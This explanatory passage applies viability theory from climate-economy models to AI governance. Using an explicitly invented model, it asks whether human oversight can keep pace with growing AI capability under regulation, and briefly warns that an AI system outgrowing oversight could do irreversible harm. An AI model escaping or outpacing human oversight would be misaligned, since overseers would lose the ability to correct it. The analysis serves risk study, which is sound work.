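In viability theory, the shelters are the kernel when only the default input is available, and the first four regions together are the kernel when all inputs are available. Kittel and colleagues estimated that, in their model of the climate and the economy, the present world was in a lake and would soon have to choose a way out. Governments could restrict economic growth and stay within the carbon limit, but would then have to manage the economy forever. Or they could speed up the change to renewable energy, exceed the limit for a time and eventually need no further policy. The model is very simple, so the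 result illustrates the choice but is not a reliable finding about the climate.

If AI capability keeps growing by default, a fixed ceiling on it has no shelter. If limits can stop growth completely, every state below the ceiling is a backwater, and regulation would have to continue without a serious lapse to stay below it. At a 1 per cent chance of a lapse each year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 39 per cent.

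The oversight constraint could have a shelter. In the invented model, companies that choose their own shares put 56 per cent of research compute into capability, which gains 14 points a year. Oversight would keep pace without any rule if its coefficient rose from 7 to about 21 and nothing else changed. Heitzig and colleagues require a shelter to withstand small disturbances, so in practice the coefficient would have to be somewhat higher. Today's state would be a glade if researchers could make oversight work three times as productive while limits were in force, because regulators could then remove the limits.

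If only much stronger AI could bring about that improvement, developers would face a choice like the one in the climate model. They could keep capability at a level that oversight can handle and accept permanent limits, or let it exceed that level for a time in the hope of reaching a shelter. The second option would be very dangerous, because the AI system might do irreversible harm on the way and nobody has shown that a shelter exists.

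Delay can remove the safer options. Heitzig and colleagues ask how long governments can put off climate policy before only permanent regulation will work. As better algorithms spread, they could raise the uncontrolled growth rate of AI capability. If that rate started at 5 points a year and rose by one point annually, while the coefficient for oversight stayed at 7, capability would outgrow oversight under every policy after two years.
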